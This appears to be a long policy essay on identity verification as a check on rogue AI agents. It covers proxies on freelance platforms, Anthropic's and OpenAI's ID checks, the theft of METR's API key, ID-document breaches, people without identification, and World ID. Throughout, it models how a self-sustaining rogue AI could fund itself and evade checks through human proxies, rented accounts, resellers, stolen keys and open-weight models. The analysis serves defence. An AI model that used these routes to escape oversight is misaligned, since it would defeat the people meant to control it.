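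In a hypothetical example, a platform has a million freelancers, 1,000 of whom work through somebody else's account. A warning sign applies to 80 percent of these impostors and 2 percent of honest freelancers. If the platform suspended everybody with that sign, it would catch 800 impostors and suspend 19,980 honest freelancers, about 25 for each impostor.

Requiring two signs would help considerably, and the alert likewise advises suspicion when several signs apply. If the signs were independent and equally reliable, the platform would catch 640 impostors and suspend about 400 honest freelancers. But they are not really independent. A person who shares an internet connection with relatives may also use a relative's bank account, so the honest freelancers the platform suspends would come disproportionately from the same poor households.

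A wrongful suspension can deprive a freelancer of a few days' pay and of years of reviews, which clients use to decide whom to hire and which are hard to rebuild. In-person interviews would reduce some of these mistakes, but a client is unlikely to pay for one before a $200 project, and a freelancer in a small town may have nowhere nearby to attend one. People without suitable documents could not pass at all.

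The U.S. Treasury can penalise employers that unknowingly pay a sanctioned worker, so some may stop hiring from certain countries, much as large banks have closed accounts in small economies.

Exclusion can also increase demand for proxies. AlgorithmWatch suggests that so many Kenyans work on other people's accounts because Remotasks, Outlier's sister company, operated there on a large scale until it closed its Kenyan business in March 2024. After the closure, many people still had the skills but had lost their legitimate way to use them. Elsewhere, families share accounts, and friends lend theirs, sometimes for free, to migrants who have no right to work.

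Platforms could reduce demand for rented accounts by letting people register where they live and narrowing the pay gap for identical work. A Kenyan mathematician would then have less reason to give a Canadian half his earnings for the use of an account. These changes would raise labour costs and would not deter a rogue AI, which cannot register truthfully anywhere. But with fewer honest workers renting accounts, platforms could treat a rented account as a stronger sign of more serious misuse.

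## Anthropic's identity check for Claude users

A rogue AI that earns money through a borrowed freelance account still needs computing power. It can do without its own GPUs by paying for access to a hosted model, which runs on an AI company's machines, but that company could then check who is paying. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users to verify their identity. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) described Claude as the first major AI chatbot with such a check. OpenAI had started verifying organisations that build on its models a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

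Anthropic says it checks users' identities to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and comply with the law. It does not mention AI systems as possible customers. The check could achieve these aims even if it would not hinder an AI system.

### Who has to show identification

According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. The routine checks could affect people who aren't suspected of anything. Company spokespeople have described a narrower use. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* quotes one as saying that the check applied to a small number of cases where activity looked fraudulent or abusive. Anthropic then added the check to its privacy policy from 8 July. In SC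 Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), another spokesperson explained that it was for accounts the company had flagged but not banned, so that their owners could appeal.

The July policy covers consumer plans, while commercial services have separate terms, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*. By the end of August, Anthropic had added a procedure for organisations, which must give their legal name, address and registration number, along with somebody's identity document. This matters for rogue AI because an agent running by itself would be more likely to use the API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model) than a chatbot subscription.

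An individual needs a phone with a camera and a physical passport, driver's licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, scans, digital identity cards and student cards. An outside company, Persona, carries out the check and holds the images. Anthropic decides how Persona may use the images and for how long. It can view records in Persona's system, for instance to review an appeal, but says it does not copy the images or train models on them.

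The privacy policy, quoted in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, also lists facial geometry templates, which are measurements of a face that software can compare. CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* found no specific retention periods for any of this data. In an earlier version of its help page, Anthropic said Persona had to delete the data within limits Anthropic set. The late August version omits that sentence, although the contract may still require deletion within those limits.

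Someone who fails can try again, use another document or contact Anthropic. Anthropic can still ban an account after its holder passes. In October 2026, several holders of Russian passports reported bans straight after the check. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* reports that one of them lived in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, and had paid for another month two days before. A second appears to have been in Russia, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not confirmed nationality as the cause. If nationality was the cause, the check excluded people for a reason unrelated to whether a human controls the account.

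### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for a government document, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, but its main checks are tied to particular products and models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a business check, an identity check or both, depending on what the customer wants to use. For a business, OpenAI may consult company registers or tax records and ask for proof that the applicant can act for the firm. A person can verify only one account or organisation. Staff cannot override or explain a refusal, but a customer who fails keeps their existing access. A rogue agent could therefore fail OpenAI's check without losing access, whereas at Anthropic it might lose a flagged account.

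OpenAI is stricter about hacking. Its models normally refuse many requests that could help an attacker, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that high refusal rates had also hampered people defending computer systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders. As of late November 2026, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some models for work such as analysing malware. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and is needed for reduced refusals on the newest models. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

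Individuals applying for Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and at least one physical security key, a small sign-in device, registered to their account. OpenAI withdraws access if they no longer have a key registered. It also had to withdraw access from some individuals and ask them to reapply because of a fault in its verification process. Organisations go through a business check by Persona and then a suitability review, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Paying does not guarantee approval, and OpenAI forbids customers to resell access or pass it on.

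### What a check adds for a hosted agent

An AI cannot hold a passport in front of a phone, so a request for one ends its use of the account unless a human proxy helps. The cost to the AI depends on when Anthropic makes the request. If an unverified account costs $1 and Anthropic flags it after five days, an agent that then opens another would pay 20 cents a day for identity, on top of the $24 a day for model access in the earlier example. If every new customer had to verify, and a proxy charged the $150 that one client on RentAHuman offered for a verified financial account, the agent would pay $30 a day for an account that lasted the same five days, which is more than it would pay for model access.

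Checking everyone would take far more of honest users' time than checking only flagged users. Anthropic estimated that verification usually takes under five minutes. At five minutes each, a million new users would spend about 83,000 hours on it, compared with about 830 hours if the company checked only the 1 percent it had flagged.

A document check can also make an account closure last. When a company closes an unverified account, the user can return with a new email address. OpenAI allows only one verification per person, so a proxy whose account it closed would have trouble verifying another account for the AI, which would need to find somebody else. This depends on the company recognising the document if it is submitted again.

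Identity checks are a weaker barrier when an agent buys model access through a reseller such as Conway Cloud, because the AI company's customer is then the reseller. Anthropic could verify the reseller's identity perfectly and still know nothing about the agents buying access through it.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Anthropic can check the identity of Claude users because it keeps Claude's weights private and every request has to reach a machine that it or a partner controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. The table shows who could still intervene.

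| How the agent gets its model | Who could check identity | Who could read its requests | What the agent loses if cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model from its developer | The developer | The developer | That developer's models |
| Open-weight model from a hosting company | The hosting company | The hosting company | One of several possible sellers |
| Open-weight model on rented GPUs | The GPU provider | Normally nobody | Its machines, until it rents others |
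| Open-weight model on its backer's own GPUs | Nobody | Nobody | Not applicable |

Anthropic's check does not affect the three open-weight arrangements. Only a hosting company or a seller of compute could check identities there, and in most countries neither is legally required to.

Anthropic and OpenAI can withhold only the difference in ability between their models and the best open ones. In the freelance test described earlier, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent of projects acceptably and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 6.3 percent. If an agent lost access to Fable 5 and fell back on an open-weight model that did only as well as GPT-5.5, its average income per attempt would drop from about $32 to $13 at the median price of $200. It could still cover its bills of $24 a day if it found enough clients, but it would have to attempt roughly two projects a day instead of fewer than one.

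### The theft of METR's key

As in the LessWrong case, a thief can spend on a verified customer's account with only its API key, the password that software uses to reach a hosted model. METR, the research organisation whose threat model of rogue agents was mentioned earlier, lost an API key in March 2026 (METR, 2026).

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server at Amazon, which held a key to METR's account for publicly available models. A fault in an app written largely by AI silently turned off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker got the key from an agent running there and used it for three weeks. The credits used would have cost about $600,000, but the model's developer had given them to METR for free. METR attributes the theft to outside attackers, and nothing in its description of the incident suggests that a rogue AI was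 behind it.

At $24 a day each, about 1,200 agents could run continuously for the same three weeks on $600,000. The comparison is rough because the attacker may have used more expensive models, but it shows how much access a thief can get from one stolen key without passing an identity check.

METR gives several reasons for not noticing sooner. Its tests normally use huge amounts of model output and produce many odd errors, so heavy use did not stand out. Not all staff could see on its dashboard when the model company was rejecting requests for exceeding the rate limit. The credits were free, so no bill arrived, and METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and started monitoring keys for unusual use.

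Losses can be easier to spot when the customer is small, though they can also be harder for that customer to bear. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia reports a February 2026 case in which three developers in Mexico said someone had used their Google key for two days. If the spending was steady, a cap at ten times their usual monthly bill would have stopped it after a little over an hour. The developers said Google had not offered to reduce the charge.

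OpenAI's rules for GPT-6 Cyber address this problem more directly than another document check would. By default, the model accepts API requests only from network addresses the customer has registered, so a thief who had only the key could not use it from elsewhere. Such protections matter more as companies restrict their best models, because a verified customer's access becomes more valuable to thieves. In May 2026, METR learned of a second group of attackers, who appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models.

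### The Cato Institute's case against broad checks

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued in November 2026 that lawmakers should be sceptical of know-your-customer mandates for AI. It breaks the case for them into eight premises and disputes all but the first, that Americans can generally trade freely and decide for themselves what records to keep. Its example is a law requiring AI companies to track customers who do cyber-related work, ask about their tasks and keep their logs.

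Such a law assumes that some transactions are clearly riskier than others. Cato doubts that regulators could separate dangerous cyber work from routine work, and expects them to regulate too broadly and drive firms out of security research. This serious objection to regulating what customers do applies much less to regulating what they can buy. To decide who may use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI only has to choose which models and settings need approval, not classify every customer's work.

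A mandate also rests on the assumption that nothing else would work. Cato would first test higher penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity. Stronger cybersecurity would help against any attacker, including an AI, and higher penalties might deter people acting on an AI's behalf.

Cato also questions the premise that more information leads to timely enforcement. It says American bank reporting cost $59 billion in a single year and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, or more than 100,000 reports for each investigation. The count leaves out other agencies' investigations and any crime the rules deterred, but it is a fair reason not to make AI companies file reports on every borderline customer. A check before high-risk access does not depend on an investigation, because an applicant who fails it does not get the model.

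Cato's most interesting objection is that companies can't precisely detect which transactions are risky. A tester working for a rural hospital and a member of a ransomware gang might send a model the same prompt, and nobody could tell them apart without knowing more about them. Cato concludes that checks would "filter for candor, more so than criminality," because criminals would lie. But the example also supports a limited check. A company that knows nothing about either user has to help both or refuse both, but if it can verify the hospital's tester, it can help that person and keep refusing strangers.

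Cato adds that users could spread their work over many accounts, much as some bank customers split their deposits. This gets around limits on quantity but is less effective against limits on capability, since ten unapproved accounts have no more access to GPT-6 Cyber than one. Users can still turn to Cato's other workaround, running an open-weight model, so restricting a model is useful only while it can do things that open ones can't.

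The privacy objection is harder to answer. Supporters of checks have to assume that companies will not collect too much data or misuse it. Cato warns that descriptions of customers' security work would give a thief a list of weak points, and that researchers and journalists might stop asking legitimate questions if they knew such records existed. A limited check covers far fewer people, but its records are more sensitive. OpenAI may ask Daybreak applicants about their security capabilities and planned work, which is close to the information that concerns Cato.

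Finally, Cato questions whether detection would lead to enforcement and whether enforcement would serve the public. It argues that American agencies have little power over foreign offenders and might pursue start-ups instead, while compliance costs would protect the largest AI companies from competition. A company can block a foreign applicant by refusing access, without going to court. But refusing access can still favour established firms, as Daybreak Red's exclusion of individual applicants suggests.

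Cato itself accepts checks when an AI company gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems. OpenAI did roughly this with its Astra model in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group, including the US government and operators of critical infrastructure, received the model's full cybersecurity capabilities. Cato could therefore accept a rule that requires checks only for a few dangerous capabilities and does not make ordinary users show a passport.

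Such a rule would do little to stop a rogue AI from earning money. An agent that writes blog posts or does freelance work does not need a hacking model, and it could keep paying $24 a day for an ordinary one. The rule would deny the agent tools for breaking into other people's systems, which would limit the harm it could do. That would matter most if Qu and colleagues are right that even a handful of self-sustaining agents could be dangerous.

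## Leaked identity documents and people who have none

Anthropic's identity check sends pictures of passports and faces to an outside company, Persona. In November 2026, six US lawmakers asked Persona and four similar companies what data they collect, how long they keep it and who can see it, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers press five identity verification firms on data retention*. The lawmakers were reacting to the theft of millions of driving licence scans from one of the five, IDScan.net.

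Identity checks can harm ordinary users. Thieves may steal the documents people submit, and those documents could help a rogue AI pass the checks. The checks may also exclude people who have no documents, people the software wrongly rejects, and people who would be in danger if they gave their names.

### The Discord and Coinbase breaches

The chat platform Discord used a customer service contractor, 5CA, to review photos of government identity documents when users appealed a decision about their age. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says an intruder compromised the contractor and may have seen the document photos of about 70,000 users. The intruder may also have taken names, email and IP addresses, messages to support staff and the last four digits of payment cards.

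The size and cause of the breach are disputed. BeyondMachines (2025) reports that the attackers claimed to have 2.1 million identity documents, and that 5CA denied that its systems had been compromised. Discord dismissed that number as part of an extortion attempt. It refused to pay, ended its work with the contractor and contacted the affected users, according to The Record.

Criminals bribed overseas support workers at the crypto exchange Coinbase to copy customer records. Infosecurity Magazine dates the breach to 26 December 2024 and its discovery to 11 May 2025. The breach affected 69,461 customers, about as many as Discord acknowledged, but the stolen data was more sensitive. According to The Record's *Nearly 70,000 impacted by Coinbase breach involving $20 million ransom demand*, it included dates of birth, bank account numbers, balances, transaction histories, and photos of passports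 and other identity documents.

Coinbase notified regulators and offered a bounty. Weiss and Roberts (2025) put the possible cost to the company at up to $400 million, or about $5,800 per affected customer. That upper figure per customer is about 150 times the $39 that the US Commerce Department expected a cloud provider to spend on checking one customer.

Neither company appears to have said how old the stolen images were. Discord's contractor needed a photo only until it had settled the appeal. Coinbase has more reason to keep documents, because an exchange may have to show a regulator whom it identified. Tighter protection against outside intruders would not have been enough at Coinbase, because the people who copied the records had access to them for their jobs.

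### The IDScan.net breach

On 1 September 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a criminal service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. The journalist Brian Krebs, whose site it is, found his own licence there. He traced the scans to IDScan.net with the help of friends and relatives who recognised the dates on their scans. IDScan.net, based in Louisiana, scans identity documents for car rental firms, cannabis shops, bars and other businesses, and says it performs more than 21 million checks a month.

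IDScan.net has confirmed the breach but not the sellers' figure. In its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026), the company says an intruder had access to part of its cloud systems from 4 April to 2 September. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, found a preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million people in the company's filing with the Illinois attorney general. The sellers were counting scans and the company was counting people, so repeat scans of the same people's licences could explain some of the gap. To explain all of it, each person would need to have been scanned about ten times on average, which seems high.

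The scan of Krebs's licence dates from June 2025, when he rented a car. If the intruder first got in the following April, IDScan.net had kept the scan for at least nine months. The sellers claimed to have been copying data for over a year. If that is true, the breach began earlier than the company says.

Nexus went offline soon after Krebs's report. The FBI and Canada's privacy commissioner opened inquiries, according to Global News' *Canada's privacy czar launches investigation of major driver's licence hack*. Several plaintiffs sued, and IDScan.net offered free credit monitoring. Smalley (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* that the company instructed search engines not to list its first notice, which made the notice hard to find.

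### How leaks can feed identity fraud

A stolen scan shows a genuine document, so the name, number and date of birth on it will match official records. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security company Cybera, told KrebsOnSecurity that people commonly use driving licences to prove their identity when they apply for credit. Some of the stolen files also include infrared and ultraviolet images, which document readers use to check hidden security features. Experts warn in KrebsOnSecurity's *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (2026) that forgers could use these images as a model. Files stolen from a company that scans documents to prevent fraud can therefore make it easier to defraud other companies' customers.

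There is a market for false documents. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Mexico's *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents* announced the seizure of two websites and a blog belonging to VerifTools, which sold counterfeit licences and passports that could defeat identity checks. Because VerifTools made counterfeits, the case doesn't show what happens to leaked scans. It is unclear how many accounts fraudsters have opened with documents from Discord, Coinbase or IDScan.net.

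A stolen scan of an identity document is most dangerous where a company asks only for a picture of the document, as some company-formation agents said they would. The scan is less useful where the company also runs a liveness check, because a rogue AI would still need a human proxy or a convincing fake to match the photograph.

### Ways to keep less, and their limits

Deleting images promptly reduces how much a thief can take, although it doesn't protect documents that pass through while the thief is inside. A rough estimate is:

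scans exposed = scans per month × (months kept + months the intruder has access)

KrebsOnSecurity cites a figure of roughly 22 million scans a month at IDScan.net. If a company of that size kept every scan for three years and an intruder had access for five months, about 900 million scans would be exposed. If it deleted each scan after a day, the number would fall to about 110 million. Both estimates assume that every scan reaches the company's cloud and that the intruder copies them all, which may not have happened at IDScan.net. Prompt deletion would prevent most of the loss, and finding the intruder sooner would reduce it further.

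Many companies keep images of identity documents because nobody has told them to delete them. IDScan.net stores new customers' scans in the cloud by default. Biometric Update found that customers needed at least the Premium plan, at $65 per device, to turn on automatic deletion, which the $35-a-month Basic plan did not offer. It also notes that there is no public evidence that this pricing contributed to the breach. Craig Keefner, a trade analyst, examined 26 companies that sell document scanning and found that ten published nothing about how long they keep the images.

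Companies also have reasons to keep some data. ID.me, another company that received the lawmakers' letter, keeps face data for up to 12 months after a customer closes an account, with some exceptions. It says this helps to catch groups that repeatedly open accounts with stolen identities. A company could instead store a code computed from the document number, which would let it recognise a proxy's passport the second time without keeping the picture, though it would have to guard the secret used to make the code.

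A company can limit leaks further by storing only the yes-or-no result of each check. This suits age checks, because a bar needs to know that a customer is over 21 but does not need to keep the customer's address. Keefner points out that a scanner that keeps nothing cannot be the source of a leak on the scale of IDScan.net's. But a cloud provider that stores only a "yes" has no name to give the police, as with an anonymous proof of humanity. It also cannot tell whether one person has opened 50 accounts.

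A face check can also run on the user's phone, so that the image never reaches a company that could leak it. In February 2026, Discord postponed a worldwide expansion of its age checks after users protested. Tangermann, in *Discord's Verification Saga Has Devolved Into a Complete Self-Inflicted Embarrassment*, reports that Discord also dropped Persona after a small British trial, because it had decided that facial age estimation must run entirely on the phone. But the company then has to trust a result from a device the user controls. That may be acceptable for estimating a teenager's age, but it is weaker evidence that a customer is human, because an AI customer could be running its own software.

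Some laws rule out early deletion. India's order makes providers keep customer records for five years after the customer leaves, and the proposed US cloud rule would have required at least two. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by requiring providers to keep a record of the check (who did it, when, and which document they saw) but not a copy of the document.

In the US, the more common gap is a law that requires the scan but sets no rules for the image. At least 27 states require age checks for adult websites. Illinois makes cannabis shops scan every customer's identity document but doesn't limit how long they can keep the image. Texas has a one-year limit on keeping face measurements, but it doesn't cover photographs of licences. Arizona forbids keeping the evidence from an age check, but only for adult websites.

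### People without official identification

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification*. That is down from 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. More than half are children whose births went unregistered, so fewer than about 400 million are adults. Few of those adults are likely to want a server with eight GPUs, but many more could want a bank account, a phone or freelance work.

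In Sub-Saharan Africa about 80 percent of adults have identification, and in nine countries the rate is below 70 percent. Men are significantly more likely than women to have it in 12 developing economies, and in Niger the gap reaches 20 percentage points. Poorer, less educated and rural people are also less likely to have it. In an earlier edition of the World Bank's data, adults in low-income countries who had no identification most often cited the paperwork required (46 percent), the distance to a registration office (44 percent) and the cost (40 percent).

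About 41 percent of adults without identification say they cannot buy a SIM card. Identity checks for SIM cards seem to make fake accounts more expensive in Japan and Australia, but similar rules can cut people in poorer countries off from mobile money and public services.

Having a document may not be enough, because about 2.1 billion more people have identification but no government-recognised way to prove their identity online. The World Bank puts the total without such a digital identity at 2.9 billion. Even in rich countries, an online-only check can exclude people who are uncomfortable with the technology. Since 28 October 2026, Americans have needed an ID.me account to log in to the Treasury's website for savings bonds. FedScoop's *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire* reports that two senators want a delay, partly because many bondholders are old. Customers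 who refuse can still access their savings through paper forms, though less conveniently. Cloud providers and freelance platforms seldom offer a similar alternative.

### People who need to stay anonymous

Some people have a passport but cannot safely show it. A dissident may fear that the government will demand the company's records, as critics of India's VPN rules warned. Someone who has fled a violent partner may fear that the partner will find the records for sale. Baldwin raised this risk after the IDScan.net breach, along with the risk to people in witness protection. Even if people in either group move and change their names, face-matching software can still recognize them.

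Even an accurate check harms these people. They must either give up the service or trust every company that holds the image with their safety. Companies would count refusals as abandoned applications, so error rates don't include this harm. Personhood credentials might help if people can trust the issuer with the data it collects.

### Error rates by group

Face-matching software gives each pair of images a similarity score, and the company chooses the minimum score that counts as a match. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) explains that scores are distributed differently across demographic groups, so a single cut-off can produce different error rates for different groups. If honest applicants from one group tend to score lower, the software will reject more of them. The company could lower the cut-off, but then more impostors would pass.

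The US General Services Administration, which runs the government's login service, tested five commercial identity-verification products on nearly 4,000 volunteers, who each submitted a selfie and a photo of an identity document. Biometric Update reports that two products treated all groups equitably and two performed poorly for at least one group. The fifth wrongly rejected 53.1 percent of genuine users, plus or minus 8.2 points. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reports that one product rejected Black participants more often and that the results were preliminary.

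It is encouraging that two products showed no large differences, but applicants cannot choose which product a company uses. The test also left out the people for whom these checks are hardest, because all the volunteers had a document to photograph.

According to *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, federal guidelines require face matching systems used by US agencies to wrongly reject fewer than 5 percent of genuine users, and no group's error rate may be more than 25 percent worse than the overall rate. The EU's border system has a stricter limit of 1 percent for wrongful rejections. Private companies elsewhere can set their own standards.

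### How many honest people a check turns away

Rogue AI accounts would presumably be rare, so even a small false-rejection rate would affect far more honest applicants than rogue ones. The ratio is:

honest people refused per rogue account stopped = (honest applicants × false-rejection rate) ÷ (rogue applicants × share stopped)

The figures in this example are invented. A cloud provider has a million honest applicants a year, and its check stops 80 percent of the rogue ones. The table shows the ratio if there are 50 rogue applicants, of which the check stops 40, and if there are five, of which it stops four.

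| False-rejection rate | Honest people refused | Per rogue account stopped (50 apply) | Per rogue account stopped (5 apply) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 25 | 250 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 125 | 1,250 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 1,250 | 12,500 |

A check that wrongly refuses 0.5 percent of honest applicants still refuses 125 of them for each rogue account it stops. Whether that is too many depends on what the rogue account would have done and on how much a refusal harms the applicant. The harm can range from a lost hour for a hobbyist who has to try another provider to the loss of a freelancer's livelihood.

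If applicants can try again and four-fifths of the honest people refused at the 0.5 percent rate then pass, only 1,000 remain excluded. Rogue applicants can try again too. If the check stops 80 percent of those it stopped the first time, it keeps out 32 of the original 50, and the number of honest people excluded for each rogue applicant kept out falls from 125 to about 31.

Checking only suspicious accounts makes a much bigger difference. Suppose monitoring flags 1 percent of honest customers and 80 percent of rogue ones, and only flagged customers have to show identification. The provider then checks 10,000 honest customers and 40 rogue ones. If nobody gets a second attempt, it wrongly refuses 50 honest customers and stops 32 rogue ones, or fewer than two honest customers refused for each rogue one stopped. However, 18 rogue accounts remain instead of ten, and all 50 can operate until monitoring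 flags them.

The average also does not show who is refused. Suppose 100,000 of the million applicants belong to a group that the software rejects 2 percent of the time, while the overall rate stays at 0.5 percent. That group would account for 2,000 of the 5,000 people refused. If the federal limit of 25 percent applied to the whole check, no more than 625 people in the group could be refused.

Checks also burden applicants who pass, because they have to hand over their documents. If the provider checks everyone and stops 40 rogue accounts, it collects documents from 25,000 honest people for each account it stops. If it checks only flagged accounts, that number falls to about 310.

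## Personhood credentials and World ID

Personhood credentials, the anonymous digital proofs mentioned in the first section, are an attempt to let customers prove they are human without showing a passport, so that there is no scan for thieves to copy. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for them. First, an issuer, such as a government or a company, must give each person at most one credential. Second, when the holder uses it at many websites, nobody must be able to connect those visits to each other or to the holder's name, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

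Cryptographers have worked on anonymous credentials since the 1980s. Adler and colleagues took up the idea because AI systems increasingly write, look and behave like people online. The personhood credentials they propose rely on an AI being unable to pass as a person offline or to break modern cryptography. Two of their paper's three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World ID, the largest system of this kind. An employee of the World ID company contributed to the ideas in the paper, but Adler and colleagues say they do not endorse World ID or any other system.

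### From enrolment to a pseudonym

At enrolment, the issuer must confirm that the applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials. It can rely on documents that people can normally get only once, such as a tax number or a passport. Many passports contain a chip with digitally signed data, which a stolen picture of the passport would not include. The issuer can instead scan part of the applicant's body, such as the iris, and compare the scan with those of everyone already enrolled. It can also ask existing members to vouch for the applicant, although someone with several separate circles of friends might get several credentials this way.

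The issuer then creates the credential. In one common design, the applicant's phone generates a secret, a random number too long to guess. The issuer signs the secret without seeing it, adding a code that only the issuer can produce but anyone can check. This is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the page inside. The issuer therefore knows who has a credential but not which secret belongs to whom.

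When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A game with two balls shows how this is possible. A colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. A friend who can see the colours can always tell whether he swapped them, while someone bluffing would guess correctly half the time. The chance of bluffing through 20 rounds is about one in a million. The man is then convinced that the balls differ, but he still does not know which one is red. The phone does something similar with numbers to show that the visitor holds a secret signed by the issuer, without revealing the secret.

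To prevent second accounts, the phone also calculates a pseudonym for each service:

pseudonym = F(secret, name of the service)

F is a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The same person always gets the same pseudonym at the same service, so the service can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. The person's pseudonyms at different services look unrelated. The zero-knowledge proof also covers this calculation, so the holder cannot make up a pseudonym. A service that wants to allow three accounts per person can include a number from 1 to 3 in the calculation.

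The cryptography protects only the credential, so websites can still recognise people by their network addresses, cookies or the timing of their visits. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) makes this point about similar technology.

### World ID's iris scans

World ID is part of World (formerly Worldcoin), a project developed by Tools for Humanity. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, describes its scanning device, the Orb, as a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are human and have not enrolled before. By April 2026, 18 million people had scanned their irises and used their credentials 150 million times, an average of about eight times each, according to company figures in Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*. That is three times the 6 million sign-ups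 the project announced in July 2024, but only about one person in 450 worldwide, so a cloud provider that accepted only World ID would turn away nearly all its customers.

World says it does not store names, government identity documents, images or biometric templates. Biometric Update's *World’s success in LatAm is based on dubious grounds* explains that the system converts the iris scan into a code of letters and numbers, deletes the image and keeps the code on servers mainly in the US. Lucía Camacho of the digital-rights group Derechos Digitales says the company uses this conversion to argue that it no longer holds personal data and has no further duties under data-protection law. Her objection is strong, because the issuer must keep a record that lets it recognise people in order to refuse them a second credential, and it is hard to see how that record could be unrelated to the person.

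Recognising returning applicants at this scale also requires a very low error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matched two people once in a billion comparisons. It has to compare each applicant with all 18 million people already enrolled, so it would wrongly refuse about 1.8 percent of honest newcomers. With a billion people enrolled, it would refuse about 63 percent. An error rate of one in a trillion would cut these figures to 0.002 percent and 0.1 percent. Issuers that rely on tax numbers avoid this problem, but they exclude people without documents, while nearly everyone has an iris or a fingerprint to scan.

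### Orders from data-protection authorities

Kenya's data-protection commissioner found that Tools for Humanity had scanned people's irises without first doing the required privacy risk assessment. The commissioner also found that offering cryptocurrency for registration violated the rule that people must give their data voluntarily. Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another* reports that the regulator has confirmed the deletion of Kenyans' biometric data.

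Brazil's regulator banned the company from paying for scans in 2025 because it thought payment could influence consent, especially among vulnerable people. In January 2025, Chile's Supreme Court ordered World to erase a 17-year-old's biometric data. In October 2025, Colombia ordered the project to close and delete its iris codes because it had violated data-protection law. Thai authorities have told World's local representative to stop collecting iris data and delete what it took from 1.2 million people.

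In São Paulo, prosecutors are suing Tools for Humanity and the Brazilian arm of Amazon's cloud business. Biometric Update's *São Paulo challenges World ID’s biometric data collection practices* reports the prosecutors' claim that operators scanned more than 400,000 people, mostly in busy, low-income areas, and paid them the equivalent of $59 to $138 each. The prosecutors want at least 240 million reais in collective compensation, or about 600 reais per person. A city council inquiry found that World kept offering rewards through its app after the national regulator had ordered it to stop. Tools for Humanity had not commented on the lawsuit when Biometric Update reported it.

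Most of these complaints concern consent and payment, and none of the reported orders is based on a cryptographic failure. An issuer that did not pay people could avoid many of the complaints, although it would probably grow more slowly. If the prosecutors are right, hundreds of thousands of people accepted an iris scan for less than the $150 that a client on RentAHuman offered for a verified financial account. Some of them might also have been willing to rent the resulting credential to a rogue AI for a similar sum.

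Orders to delete data can also weaken the limit of one credential per person. If an issuer deletes everything that lets it recognise 1.2 million people, those people could presumably each get a second credential unless the issuer has also cancelled their first.

### Proof that a person stands behind an AI agent

World has recently turned to businesses and AI agents. World ID for Zoom, which became generally available to Zoom's business customers on 18 October 2026, lets call participants prove that they are human rather than deepfakes. Torpey notes that some of the first financial firms due to try it, or their crypto arms, had also bought World's token, so their interest is weak evidence of independent demand. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World has also launched banking tools that combine liveness checks, cryptographic credentials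 and verification of AI agents.

Adler and colleagues described how a person could use a credential to vouch for an agent, showing a service that somebody is behind the agent without revealing who. If the agent does harm and its backer fails to deal with it, the service can suspend the backer's right to vouch for agents there. The service can also see when several agents share a backer, which would help it close the accounts of a group of rogue copies together.

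A credential does not establish that the backer controls the agent. A human proxy could vouch for a rogue AI and collect a fee without checking what it does. Requiring proof of humanity in a video call would expose a generated face, but not the real people who attended interviews on behalf of North Korean workers. Like the know-your-agent checks described earlier, the credential would be more useful when an honest developer has lost control of an agent and can withdraw their backing. It does not limit what the agent may buy.

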